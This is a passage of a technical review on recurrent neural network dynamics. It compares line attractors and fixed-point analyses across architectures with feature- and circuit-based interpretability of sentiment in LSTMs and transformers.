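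Each hidden state can be split into three parts: the average state at that position in the sequence, the average remaining effect of the current word, and a remainder. The position parts of the encoder and decoder followed matching, roughly circular paths, so the decoder attended to the right place. With $N$ possible input words, the word parts of the encoder states pointed to the corners of an $(N-1)$-dimensional simplex. Each corner matched the readout vector for the translation of its word.

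This supports the softmax argument, because the network again selects one of $N$ outputs from relative scores. But here the simplex represents the current word, and the network doesn't accumulate anything along it. A version without recurrent connections also matched its word parts to the readout vectors and solved the task in much the same way. A simplex in the hidden states therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has an attractor manifold. Showing that also requires finding slow points and slow modes, as Aitken and colleagues had done in their text classifiers.

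In a third version, without attention, each state had to carry information about several words, and splitting the states into position and word parts explained little. This was also true, to a lesser extent, of real translation from English to French, where removing the position part reduced the variance of a given word's encoder states by only 8% in the recurrent network with attention, compared with 90% on an artificial command language.

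## Whether different architectures learn the same dynamics

Researchers have found line attractors in both gated and vanilla networks, despite their different update rules. If architecture made no difference, a researcher could study the simplest network that does a task and apply the explanation to the others. Neuroscientists could also expect the same mechanism in a brain that does the task. But two networks can have "the same dynamics" in several senses, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

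### Three senses of "the same"

Two networks have the same geometry if the states one visits are a stretched or rotated copy of the states the other visits. They have the same topology if they have the same kinds of fixed points and the same routes between those points. They have the same linear dynamics if the modes near their fixed points have the same time constants and store the same parts of the input.

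Networks can agree in one sense and differ in another. Take two networks with one unit each and no input:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1}, \qquad k_t = 0.5\,k_{t-1}$$

The networks with update rules $F(h) = 0.9h$ and $G(h) = 0.5h$ both have a single attractor at 0. Two systems are topologically conjugate if a continuous map $\varphi$ with a continuous inverse turns every trajectory of one into a trajectory of the other, which means $\varphi(F(h)) = G(\varphi(h))$. Here $\varphi$ keeps the sign of $h$ and raises its size to the power 6.58, because $0.9^{6.58} \approx 0.5$. The two networks are therefore topologically conjugate, but the first has a time constant of 9.5 steps and the second 1.4 steps, so conjugacy doesn't determine how long a memory lasts.

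### 2,880 networks per task

The largest test of the claim is *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained every combination of four architectures (vanilla RNN, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They tuned the training settings for each of these 96 configurations, then trained it from 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

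The three tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine wave and context-dependent integration, a version of the motion-and-colour task. In this version the network receives two noisy streams for 30 steps and has to output the running total of the relevant one. Mante and colleagues had asked only for a choice at the end, so this version requires an integrator much more directly.

### Comparing shapes and comparing routes

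Their measure of geometry is singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares two networks as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. In each network, keep only the principal components that are needed to capture about 95% of the variance.
3. Find the weighted sum of the first network's components and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly. Then find the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
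4. Average these correlations and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.

The SVCCA distance is zero if one network's states are a stretched or rotated copy of the other's, but it can be above zero if they are a bent copy. Suppose two networks each store a score $s$ between −1 and 1 along a line attractor, and both read it out perfectly. The first network's line is bent into a U, with states at $(s, s^2)$, and the second's into an S, with states at $(s, s^3 - 0.6s)$. If all scores are equally common, the two correlations are 1 and 0. The distance is then 0.5, even though both networks store the same number in the same way.

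For topology, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned the fixed points of each memory network into a graph. They started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. The shares are the entries of a matrix, with one row and one column per fixed point. For the two-dimensional system with attractors at (−1, −½) and (1, ½) and a saddle between them, the matrix is:

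$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

States near either attractor return to it, and states near the saddle (the middle row) go to each attractor half the time. The one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has the same matrix, although it is one-dimensional and its middle fixed point is a repeller rather than a saddle. To compare two networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues ordered the fixed points by their readouts and measured the distance between the two matrices.

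### What agreed and what differed

They then drew maps on which each network is a dot and similar networks lie close together, and looked for clusters:

| Task | Geometry | Fixed points | Linear dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | Clusters by architecture and activation function | No clear clusters | Compared only for stability |
| Sine wave | Clusters by both | No clear clusters | One slightly unstable oscillation, with small differences in frequency |
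| Integration | Clusters by both | Clusters by activation function | One slow mode in vanilla networks, many in gated ones |

The memory task provides the best evidence for a shared topology, because the graphs were similar even where the networks differed by SVCCA. The sine-wave result is less informative because each network has just one fixed point per input frequency, so their topologies could not differ much.

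In the integration task, every architecture formed an approximate line attractor, but the graphs clustered by activation function. The clustering could be partly an artefact of the search, because the graphs' nodes are slow points along a line, linked to their nearest neighbours.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how many modes the integration uses by feeding one unit of relevant input into the linear approximation and removing the modes one at a time, starting with the fastest. The vanilla networks needed only one mode, with an eigenvalue of about 1, while in the gated networks many modes with eigenvalues near 1 each contributed. The researchers regard the gated networks' solution as essentially the same strategy in more dimensions.

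That is reasonable for the output over 30 steps. Five modes that each hold a fifth of the total give the same answer as one mode holding all of it, and even a mode with a time constant of 100 steps still has 74% of its value after 30 steps. But with five slow modes, a disturbance can persist in five directions instead of one, so the two kinds of network could behave quite differently on noisier or longer sequences.

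SVCCA also doesn't reliably separate trained networks from untrained ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave the inputs of the integration task to trained and untrained vanilla networks. In one example, SVCCA rated a trained tanh network as more similar to two untrained networks than to a trained ReLU network. The untrained networks can't do the task, but all four networks received the same inputs, and this alone produces some similarity. A high SVCCA score between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

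### How far the agreement goes

The graph comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the memory networks that didn't have the most common number. These were less than 10% of the memory networks, and the agreement among the rest is itself a sign of universality. But the discarded networks were the most likely to have a different topology, and the paper doesn't break them down by architecture. If nearly 10% of the 2,880 networks were discarded and all of these were vanilla, the comparison would exclude almost 40% of the vanilla networks.

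Earlier results also show that the task doesn't determine the full arrangement of fixed points. Three independent copies of the bistable unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ would have 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 points with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit network had 26, two of them with four unstable directions, so the routes between its memories are different.

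All three tasks have only a handful of inputs and outputs. On text, vanilla networks are the main exception. The vanilla network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews has an unstable oscillation, so in the linear approximation some small deviations from the line attractor spiral outward instead of returning to it.

The networks differ more in their use of word order. The shuffling test on Yelp reviews showed that the gated networks use it, unlike the vanilla network. Networks can therefore count words by the same mechanism and still differ in whether "not" changes the effect of the words after it. Comparing their line attractors wouldn't reveal this difference, because the change happens when the state is off the line.

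### What the gates contribute

The many slow modes of gated networks have a simple source. For a GRU without its reset gate, the recurrent Jacobian at a fixed point is:

$$J^{\text{rec}} = G + (I - G)\,D\,W^{ch}$$

Here $G$ is a diagonal matrix of the update gate's values, $D$ contains the slopes of the activation function, and $W^{ch}$ contains the candidate's recurrent weights. If a unit's gate is 1, its row in the second term is zero, and its row in $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a row of the identity matrix. Each such unit contributes an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whatever the recurrent weights are. If 60 of 100 gates are 1, the network has at least 60 modes that don't decay.

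In a vanilla network the Jacobian is just $D\,W^{hh}$, so an eigenvalue near 1 requires a precise balance between the weights and the activation slopes. Training has to find this balance for every slow mode. If the task requires only one slow mode, little in training pushes the network to form more.

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, worked out the general case for large networks with random weights. The eigenvalues depend crucially on the spread of the weights that feed the update gate. With no spread, they fill a disc, much as in a vanilla network. As the spread grows, the gates act more like switches that are either open or shut. In the limit of large spread, and without constant terms, half of the gates are open and roughly half of the eigenvalues are 1. The forget gate of an LSTM, which sets how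 much of the memory cell to retain, has a similar effect.

The GRU's reset gate changes the size of the largest eigenvalue and the number of fixed points. Let $a$ be the strength of the candidate's recurrent weights, scaled to be independent of the number of units. Without constant terms, the zero state is the only fixed point if $a$ is below about 1.41. Between 1.41 and 2, the zero state is stable, but a reset gate with a large enough spread of weights adds many unstable fixed points and makes chaotic activity possible. Above 2, the zero state is also unstable.

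Can and colleagues connect their result to the line attractors in sentiment networks. The result also fits the findings from the integration task, where gated networks had many slow modes and vanilla networks had one. But the theory describes networks before training, and training changes the weights. An untrained GRU with many slow modes doesn't yet count positive and negative words, because the modes aren't aligned with the inputs and the readout. Training a GRU may consist mostly of aligning slow modes that the gates already provide.

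### Several solutions to one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached what they call a "superficially opposite" conclusion. Their simplest example is a continuous-time network with two units and four weights:

$$\dot x = -x + W \tanh(x)$$

The state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. Training 10,000 copies from random weights produced qualitatively different solutions. In one, the state settles at an attractor near the target. In another, it circles on a limit cycle that passes near the target. In a third, it passes the target at the right moment and then decays to zero.

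Recurrence allows many solutions because different weight matrices can produce the same final state, even in a linear network with only two steps. Let $W$ rotate the state by 45 degrees, so that (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71) and then to (0, 1). The matrix $-W$ reaches the same final state, because the two minus signs cancel, but passes through (−0.71, −0.71). If the task also specified the state after the first step, only one of the two matrices would work. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in linear recurrent networks that receive a target only at the end of the sequence, where the hidden activity can change sign at every step.

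Turner and colleagues then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In the first task, the network compares the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. During the delay, some networks stored the first pulse's strength at slow points, and others stored it on limit cycles. The networks with limit cycles still answered correctly even though the delay varied from trial to trial, which meant the second pulse could arrive at any point in the cycle.

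In another task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after an interval equal to the one between them. Some networks used separate paths through the state space for the two intervals, while others used the same path twice. Turner and colleagues simulated each network for a long time and summarized its behaviour as a graph. Each node is a region of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, so the graph doesn't require fixed points. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks, so the solutions varied but were far from arbitrary.

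Many of the differences appeared only on inputs outside the training range. The networks were trained on intervals of 20 to 50 steps, and when given longer ones, some produced the third pulse before the second had arrived. So two networks with identical outputs on ordinary tests can use different algorithms, and testing them on longer sequences is an easy way to tell them apart.

Architecture made some solutions more likely than others. Turner and colleagues trained vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs on the interval task, and some types of solution appeared in all three architectures. But the most common type among the GRUs didn't occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks. This is direct evidence against full universality, because the solutions differed in topology as well as geometry.

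Turner and colleagues also tested context-dependent integration, one of the tasks from the 2019 study. Their networks differed quantitatively but not qualitatively on this task, which agrees with the 2019 result. They conjecture that the number of solutions depends on when a task requires a meaningful output. The 2019 tasks require one at every step, while theirs require one only at the end of a trial.

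### A measure for dynamics

Comparing networks by their fixed points requires knowing each network's update rule and searching for the points. Comparing the graphs in the 2019 study also requires equal numbers of points. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a three-step method that needs only recorded states.

The first is to join each recorded state to several earlier ones, so that every data point contains a short history. This makes nonlinear or partly hidden dynamics easier to describe with linear equations. For example, one reading of a sine wave isn't enough to predict the next, since the wave could be rising or falling, but two consecutive readings are enough. The next reading is then given by the linear rule $y_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,y_t - y_{t-1}$, where $\omega$ is the angle the wave advances per step.

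The second step is to fit a matrix $A$ that predicts each data point from the one before. The third is to compare the matrices of two networks, after rotating or reflecting the coordinates of one to match the other as well as possible:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\,\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

DSA takes the minimum over all rotations and reflections $C$. The two one-unit networks with factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are topologically conjugate, but the distance between them is 0.4. DSA is therefore closer to comparing linear dynamics than comparing topology, although Ostrow and colleagues present it as a test of conjugacy.

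Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-bit memory task, using the same four architectures and two activation functions as the 2019 study. A measure of geometry again separated the architectures, but dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) did not. The DSA distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier could barely predict the architecture from them. This supports the 2019 result with a method that doesn't discard networks for having an unusual number of fixed points.

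A measure that gave a low distance for every pair of networks would pass the same test. Ostrow and colleagues therefore also compared three kinds of noisy network, which had two attractors, a line attractor or a single attractor, and adjusted the inputs until the average trajectories looked the same. DSA distinguished the three kinds, but the measure of geometry didn't.

DSA doesn't account for how inputs affect the dynamics, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out. This matters for text because a sentiment network gets a new input at every step, and its response to "not" depends on how one word changes the effect of the next. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes an extension that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs and compares each part.

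### Which tasks make solutions converge

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* used DSA to study how solutions vary among networks with the same architecture. It covers 3,400 vanilla networks trained on four tasks: remembering bits, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses, and tracking position from speed and direction. In the basic setup, 50 networks of 128 units start from different random weights and train on the same task until they reach a similar error.

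The study measures differences at three levels. For dynamics, it averages the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, it reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before comparing them, since their order is arbitrary. For behaviour, it doubles the length of the trial (or of the delay between two pulses) and measures how much the networks' errors vary.

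Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike. This happened when a network had to do several copies of the task at once, such as remembering more bits, and in the two-pulse task when the delay was longer or the network had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. In each case, behaviour on longer trials also became more consistent. The likely reason is that each added demand rules out some solutions that would have been good enough before.

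The weights became less alike at the same time. Networks can therefore have similar dynamics without similar connections, and comparing their weight matrices can't establish whether they share a mechanism. Making the networks larger reduced the differences at all three levels, as did penalties on the structure of the weights. The 2019 study used a weight penalty in every configuration, which may have contributed to the agreement it found.

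A sentiment classifier gets only one label per review, so by the conjecture of Turner and colleagues, its solutions should vary. But reviews differ in length, and the readout has to be right whenever the text stops, so the network needs a usable score after almost every word. This is close to requiring an output at every step, which could explain why such different architectures all form a line attractor. That explanation is still a guess, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the best network for each architecture and dataset and didn't compare random seeds.

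Networks trained on the same task can also agree only in part. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, training runs on the same task produced different internal structures, but in most runs the units behind one of the rhythms were relatively independent of the others. Analyzing a single network can't show whether a feature like this recurs across runs or is particular to that run.

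### Solutions that training rarely finds

All these comparisons use networks trained in the ordinary way, which may favour some solutions over others that work equally well. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tested this by training networks one after another and penalising each new one if a linear model could predict its activity from that of the earlier networks. On every task tested, the later networks kept information in patterns of activity that change over time, instead of using fixed-point attractors and slow manifolds.

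In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from trained 64-unit tanh networks that stored three bits at eight stable fixed points. They looked for directions in which the weights could change with almost no effect on the output. They took a small step in such a direction, used gradient descent to correct any change in the output, and repeated the process.

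After many steps in random directions of this kind, the eight fixed points had disappeared, but the network still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy. Between pulses, its state kept moving within one of eight separate regions, but mostly in directions that don't affect the readout, so the output stayed constant. Eight fixed points are therefore one way to store three bits, and so many networks have them because of the training method as well as the task.

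In the same experiment, the altered networks were about as far from the original, by both DSA and a measure of geometry, as an independently trained network would be. A similarity score in the normal range therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks have the same fixed points, so supporting a claim about topology still requires searching for those points.

Huang and colleagues also steered the changes to make the networks as different from the original as possible. One of the resulting networks recovered less well from disturbances to its state, and another gradually lost its memory during long delays. Training with noise or longer delays would probably rule out both. But some of the alternative networks trained with the similarity penalty did better than ordinary ones on difficult conditions that were not part of training.

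## Comparison with the search for features and circuits

Most researchers who try to explain current language models look for features and circuits rather than fixed points. Features are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activations. Circuits are sets of features or units, and the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. For sentiment, these researchers look for the direction that represents it and the weights that write to or read from that direction. Researchers who study fixed points examine how the whole hidden state moves and where it settles. Both approaches have produced detailed results on sentiment, so it is a good problem for comparing them.

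### The sentiment neuron

Two years before the line-attractor study, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's final memory cell, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB reviews, thresholding this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

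Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. The reviews were mostly favourable at +1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, although the unfavourable ones sometimes contained positive sentences. This is direct evidence that the unit influences the output. The original study of the line attractor had no comparable experiment.

Other units in the network carry the same information as the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the neuron, and accuracy on the Stanford sentences hardly changed (91.87% instead of 91.76%). The neuron alone gave 88.52%, and classifiers based on 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than that. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, after the network had read the text with it in place, so their experiment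 doesn't show that the network could process sentiment without the neuron.

In a second experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, and accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. One added word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%, no better than chance. In the Yelp LSTM, ten typical positive or negative words would move the state by at most about a fifth of its range. The comparison is rough because the networks and datasets differ, but the byte-level network seems to give recent text much more weight than an integrator would. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as an "online estimate of the local sentiment".

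When Donnelly and Roegiest gave the classifier the average of the states over the whole text, accuracy with the added "Wonderful" was 89.13%. Averaging combines information from across the text, roughly as a line attractor does inside the network. A list of features would not show whether the network forgot sentiment after ten words or after a thousand. Linearizing the network would give the time constant of this forgetting, but neither paper did this.

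### Sentiment directions in transformers

Transformers keep a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and update it layer by layer, instead of carrying a single hidden state from word to word. Components called attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in these vectors, using the transformer families GPT-2 and Pythia.

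The simplest of the five methods averages the vectors of positive adjectives and subtracts the average for negative ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the five methods found directions with pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A random direction had cosine similarities of about 0.02 or less with these directions.

To test whether a model uses such a direction, they ran it on two texts of opposite sentiment and swapped one number between the runs. Let $a$ be a token's vector in the first text, $b$ the corresponding vector in the second, and $d$ the sentiment direction with length 1. The replacement vector is:

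$$a' = a - (a \cdot d)\,d + (b \cdot d)\,d$$

Directional patching swaps only the component along $d$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. With the most effective direction, the swap reversed a Pythia model's prediction on every template sentence and on 53.5% of matched pairs from the Stanford data. With a direction found by simple clustering, it reversed the prediction on 14.8% of the Stanford pairs. The most effective method chooses $d$ to maximize the effect of the swap, so it could overfit. But it fits $d$ to templates, so the result on real sentences is fair evidence.

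In the later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy on Stanford sentences that the model had classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, with chance at 50%. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a drop almost half as large. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must be collecting the sentiment of the surrounding words there.

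These commas and full stops matter more when more text follows them. The 2023 paper used short stories containing sentences such as "John loves parties", followed by irrelevant text and then a question about John's mood. Changing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing it in the phrases before them when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens. In a recurrent network, the extra text would give the stored score time to decay. In these transformers, later tokens can't alter the vector at an earlier full stop, so the information there doesn't decay, and its effect depends on whether later attention heads still read it.

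Tigges and colleagues also traced a circuit of nine attention heads for their template reviews. Some heads move sentiment from the adjective and verb to a later occurrence of the word "movie". Others read from all three words and write to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3% of predictions, compared with 97% when they patched all directions. One direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the circuit passes on.

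Negation works differently here than in the GRU, where "not" pushes the state off the line and changes the effect of the next word. In "Don't doubt it", the vector for "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side over several layers. With most of their methods, the researchers found this reversal in nearly all of 27 similar examples. They didn't identify the weights that cause it, but they suspect the layers between the attention heads.

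A shared direction can also leave out most of what distinguishes two texts. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In three model families, the average difference between positive and negative versions had a cosine of at least 0.95 with a common sentiment direction. But this direction accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference.

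Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose each difference consists of a part of length 1 that all the differences share and a part of length 2, at right angles to it, that is unrelated from one difference to the next. The shared part then accounts for 1/5 of each difference's squared length. In an average of 100 such differences, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.2, so the average has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared direction.

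Part of the remainder depends on tone, so it isn't just noise. Du and colleagues used it to change the tone of Llama's output, and the output kept the intended sentiment in 98.7% of cases. Emotions more generally seem to have usable directions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that linear classifiers trained on one kind of text transferred well to others, and that steering worked across languages.

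### Matching the terms

In a recurrent sentiment classifier, most terms of one approach have a counterpart in the other:

| Question about the running score | Features and circuits | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the network store it? | Sentiment direction | Direction of the line, $r_1$ |
| Which inputs change it? | Weights that write to the direction | Left eigenvector $\ell_1$ and input Jacobian |
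| How does it affect the prediction? | Weights that read from the direction | Readout weights |
| How long does it last? | No standard counterpart | Eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ |

A sentiment neuron is the special case in which the line attractor lies along the axis of one unit. The two-unit network that processed "Delicious soup, friendly staff, awful music" was built this way, with a right eigenvector of (1, 0) and a left eigenvector of (1, 1).

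Looking for a single sentiment direction hides the difference between these two vectors. Right after "music", the state of that network was (0.22, −0.09), and without further words it would settle at (0.13, 0). A linear classifier trained to predict the current score would learn to read the state along (1, 0), which gives 0.22, while one trained to predict the settled score would read it along (1, 1), which gives 0.13. Two methods can therefore find different directions for a feature in a recurrent network and both be correct, because they predict different quantities.

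### Missing time and missing wiring

A direction that tracks sentiment needn't store it. Let $v$ be +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for every other word, and compare two networks with one unit each:

$$h_t = v(x_t), \qquad k_t = k_{t-1} + v(x_t)$$

If the text starts with neutral words, both units rise at "good" and fall at "bad", so a researcher who looks only at the response to these words would label both as sentiment units. The first network forgets each word at the next step, while the second keeps a running total. A researcher using the circuits approach can detect this difference by including the recurrent weights in the analysis, or by changing the state and checking whether the change lasts, but can't detect it from a list of features and the words that activate them.

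Fixed points have the opposite gap. Take two linear networks in continuous time, $\dot x = -x + Wx$, with these weights:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both networks have the same line attractor, which consists of all states whose two entries add to zero. The first network maintains it through mutual inhibition alone, while the second also needs each unit to excite itself. Removing all self-connections leaves the first network unchanged but makes the stored value in the second decay with a time constant of 2. A plot of the fixed points wouldn't reveal this difference.

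The complete Jacobian does contain this information, since it comes from the weights. But for 200 units it has 40,000 entries, and knowing its slowest mode isn't enough to identify which connections make that mode slow. Langdon and Engel (2025) make the same criticism in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*: fixed points and linearization show how the state flows, but not how the connections produce that flow.

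### Prediction and intervention

The two approaches also differ in what counts as a successful explanation. Researchers who linearize a network usually check whether the approximation predicts the next state. This tests the whole state at once, and in the sentiment work it revealed errors that accumulated over many words. But Langdon and Engel point out that a model can fit trajectories well and still have the wrong mechanism.

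Circuit researchers rely more on interventions. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. In patching, they replace it with the value from another input. These tests show whether a component matters to the output, but interventions can push a network into states it never normally visits. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes pushing a model's activations along an axis from joy to anger. Three raters who didn't know the intended emotion agreed that the tone had shifted as planned, but pushing towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components can compensate for its loss.

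Interventions are necessary because a network may not use everything that a classifier can read from its state. Langdon and Engel trained a network on a version of the motion-and-colour task and fitted a linear decoder to read the strength of the motion. The decoder detected a strong motion signal even when only colour mattered. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly affected the network's choices, but pushing it along a motion direction from their own model did affect them. Similarly, an input orthogonal to the left eigenvector of the slow mode can be decodable from the state but have little effect on the network's choices.

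In a recurrent network, the timing of an intervention matters too. If a researcher removes a component only once, the next few words may restore it, and a component added only once may decay. The test of the GRU's modifier subspace avoided the first problem by repeating the removal after every word.

### Deriving the dynamics from the weights

In some networks, the weights give the dynamics almost directly. Suppose a continuous-time network with $N$ units has a recurrent weight matrix of rank one, which means that two vectors, $m$ and $n$, determine all its entries: $J = m n^{\top}/N$. The network receives an input $u$ through a vector of input weights $I$:

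$$\dot x = -x + J\,\phi(x) + I u$$

The recurrent term always points along $m$, whatever the state is. If the state starts at zero, it therefore stays in the plane of $m$ and $I$, so $x = \kappa m + v I$. The number $v$ is a smoothed version of the input, and $\kappa$ is the quantity that the recurrent connections maintain. Substituting this into the equation gives:

$$\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i\,\phi(\kappa m_i + v I_i)$$

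A single equation now describes the network's memory, regardless of the number of units. If the activity is small, $\phi(x)$ is close to $x$ for tanh units, and the equation becomes:

$$\dot\kappa \approx \left(\frac{n\cdot m}{N} - 1\right)\kappa + \frac{n\cdot I}{N}\,v$$

The vectors $m$ and $n$ determine the features, the wiring and the time constant. The eigenvalue of the memory is $n\cdot m/N - 1$, which is zero, as a line attractor requires, when $n\cdot m = N$. If $n\cdot m/N$ is 0.9, the stored value decays with a time constant of 10. The right eigenvector $m$ gives the direction of storage, and the left eigenvector $n$ determines which inputs enter the memory. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* uses nearly the same terms, with $n$ as the "input-selection vector" and $m$ as the output vector.

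A rank-one network may reproduce the behaviour of a trained network, even though ordinary training doesn't produce rank-one weights. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fitted low-rank networks to the activity of vanilla networks trained without a restriction on rank. Rank one was enough for a context-dependent decision task, but keeping only the largest components of the trained weight matrix required a rank of four or five for similar accuracy. This suggests that much of the trained matrix has little effect on the activity that matters for the task.

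The fitted network contained two groups of units whose responsiveness changed with context. Silencing the corresponding units in the original network confirmed their predicted roles. The analysis goes beyond finding a line attractor because it identifies units whose removal should impair a particular part of the task.

Even here, the activity doesn't determine every weight. When Valente and colleagues fitted networks to activity from a known rank-one network, the correlation between the original and recovered weights was only 0.57. It rose to 0.99 after the researchers removed the parts of the weights that can't affect the dynamics. In the equation for $\kappa$ above, a change to $n$ at right angles to both $m$ and $I$ has no effect as long as $\phi$ is close to linear. Someone reading a circuit from individual weights would give such differences too much importance.

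The same reduction to a few dimensions let Pals and colleagues find all the fixed points of some low-rank networks, but it has two limits for text. Word vectors have many dimensions, and Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025) found in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* that high-dimensional inputs can make the activity high-dimensional even if the recurrent weights have low rank. The equations above also have no gates, and in a GRU, low-rank candidate weights wouldn't be enough to give a simple equation for the memory.

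### Latent circuits

Langdon and Engel take a similar approach but build a small circuit with named parts. Their main example is a network of 50 units that judges either motion or colour, depending on a cue. They fit its activity $y$ with $y = Qx$, where $x$ contains the activity of eight nodes and $Q$ maps it onto the 50 units. Two nodes stand for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for the choice. The nodes influence each other through their own recurrent weights, $w_{\text{rec}}$.

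If the small circuit describes the large network exactly, their weights must satisfy:

$$Q^{\top} W_{\text{rec}}\, Q = w_{\text{rec}}$$

This is a real test because the method fits only the activity and the output, without using the large network's weights $W_{\text{rec}}$. The two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.89. In the small circuit, the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits the motion nodes.

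The equation also translates a change to one connection in the small circuit into a pattern of changes across the large network. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from motion context to colour, the large network made the errors that the small circuit predicted, with colour starting to influence its decisions about motion.

Langdon and Engel reconcile this with the selection-vector account of Mante and colleagues, in which the irrelevant input isn't suppressed but fails to enter the slow mode. They linearized their own networks and found a selection vector there as well. They conclude that this vector, a left eigenvector of the linearized dynamics, is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. It describes which signal the inhibitory connections allow to last.

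The result for the monkeys is less certain. The small circuit also showed suppression when fitted to the brain recordings, but its subspace accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the two animals. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes, the fitted model showed less suppression, as earlier analyses had, so the conclusion depends partly on the kind of model one fits. Suppression was weaker on error trials, which supports their account.

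The method would be harder to use on a sentiment network. The task supplied the eight nodes in the earlier example, but nobody knows in advance which nodes a sentiment classifier needs for thousands of words and their modifiers. One could start with one node for the score and two for the modifier directions, then test whether the circuit predicts the effect of changing the GRU's weights.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

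In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in a larger recurrent network without searching for fixed points. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which apply the same weights at every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each with one value per square.

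Many of these channels have a simple meaning. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means the agent will later push a box on that square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels, and together they hold the network's plan. Of the 96 channels, they classified 59 as path channels and couldn't label 21.

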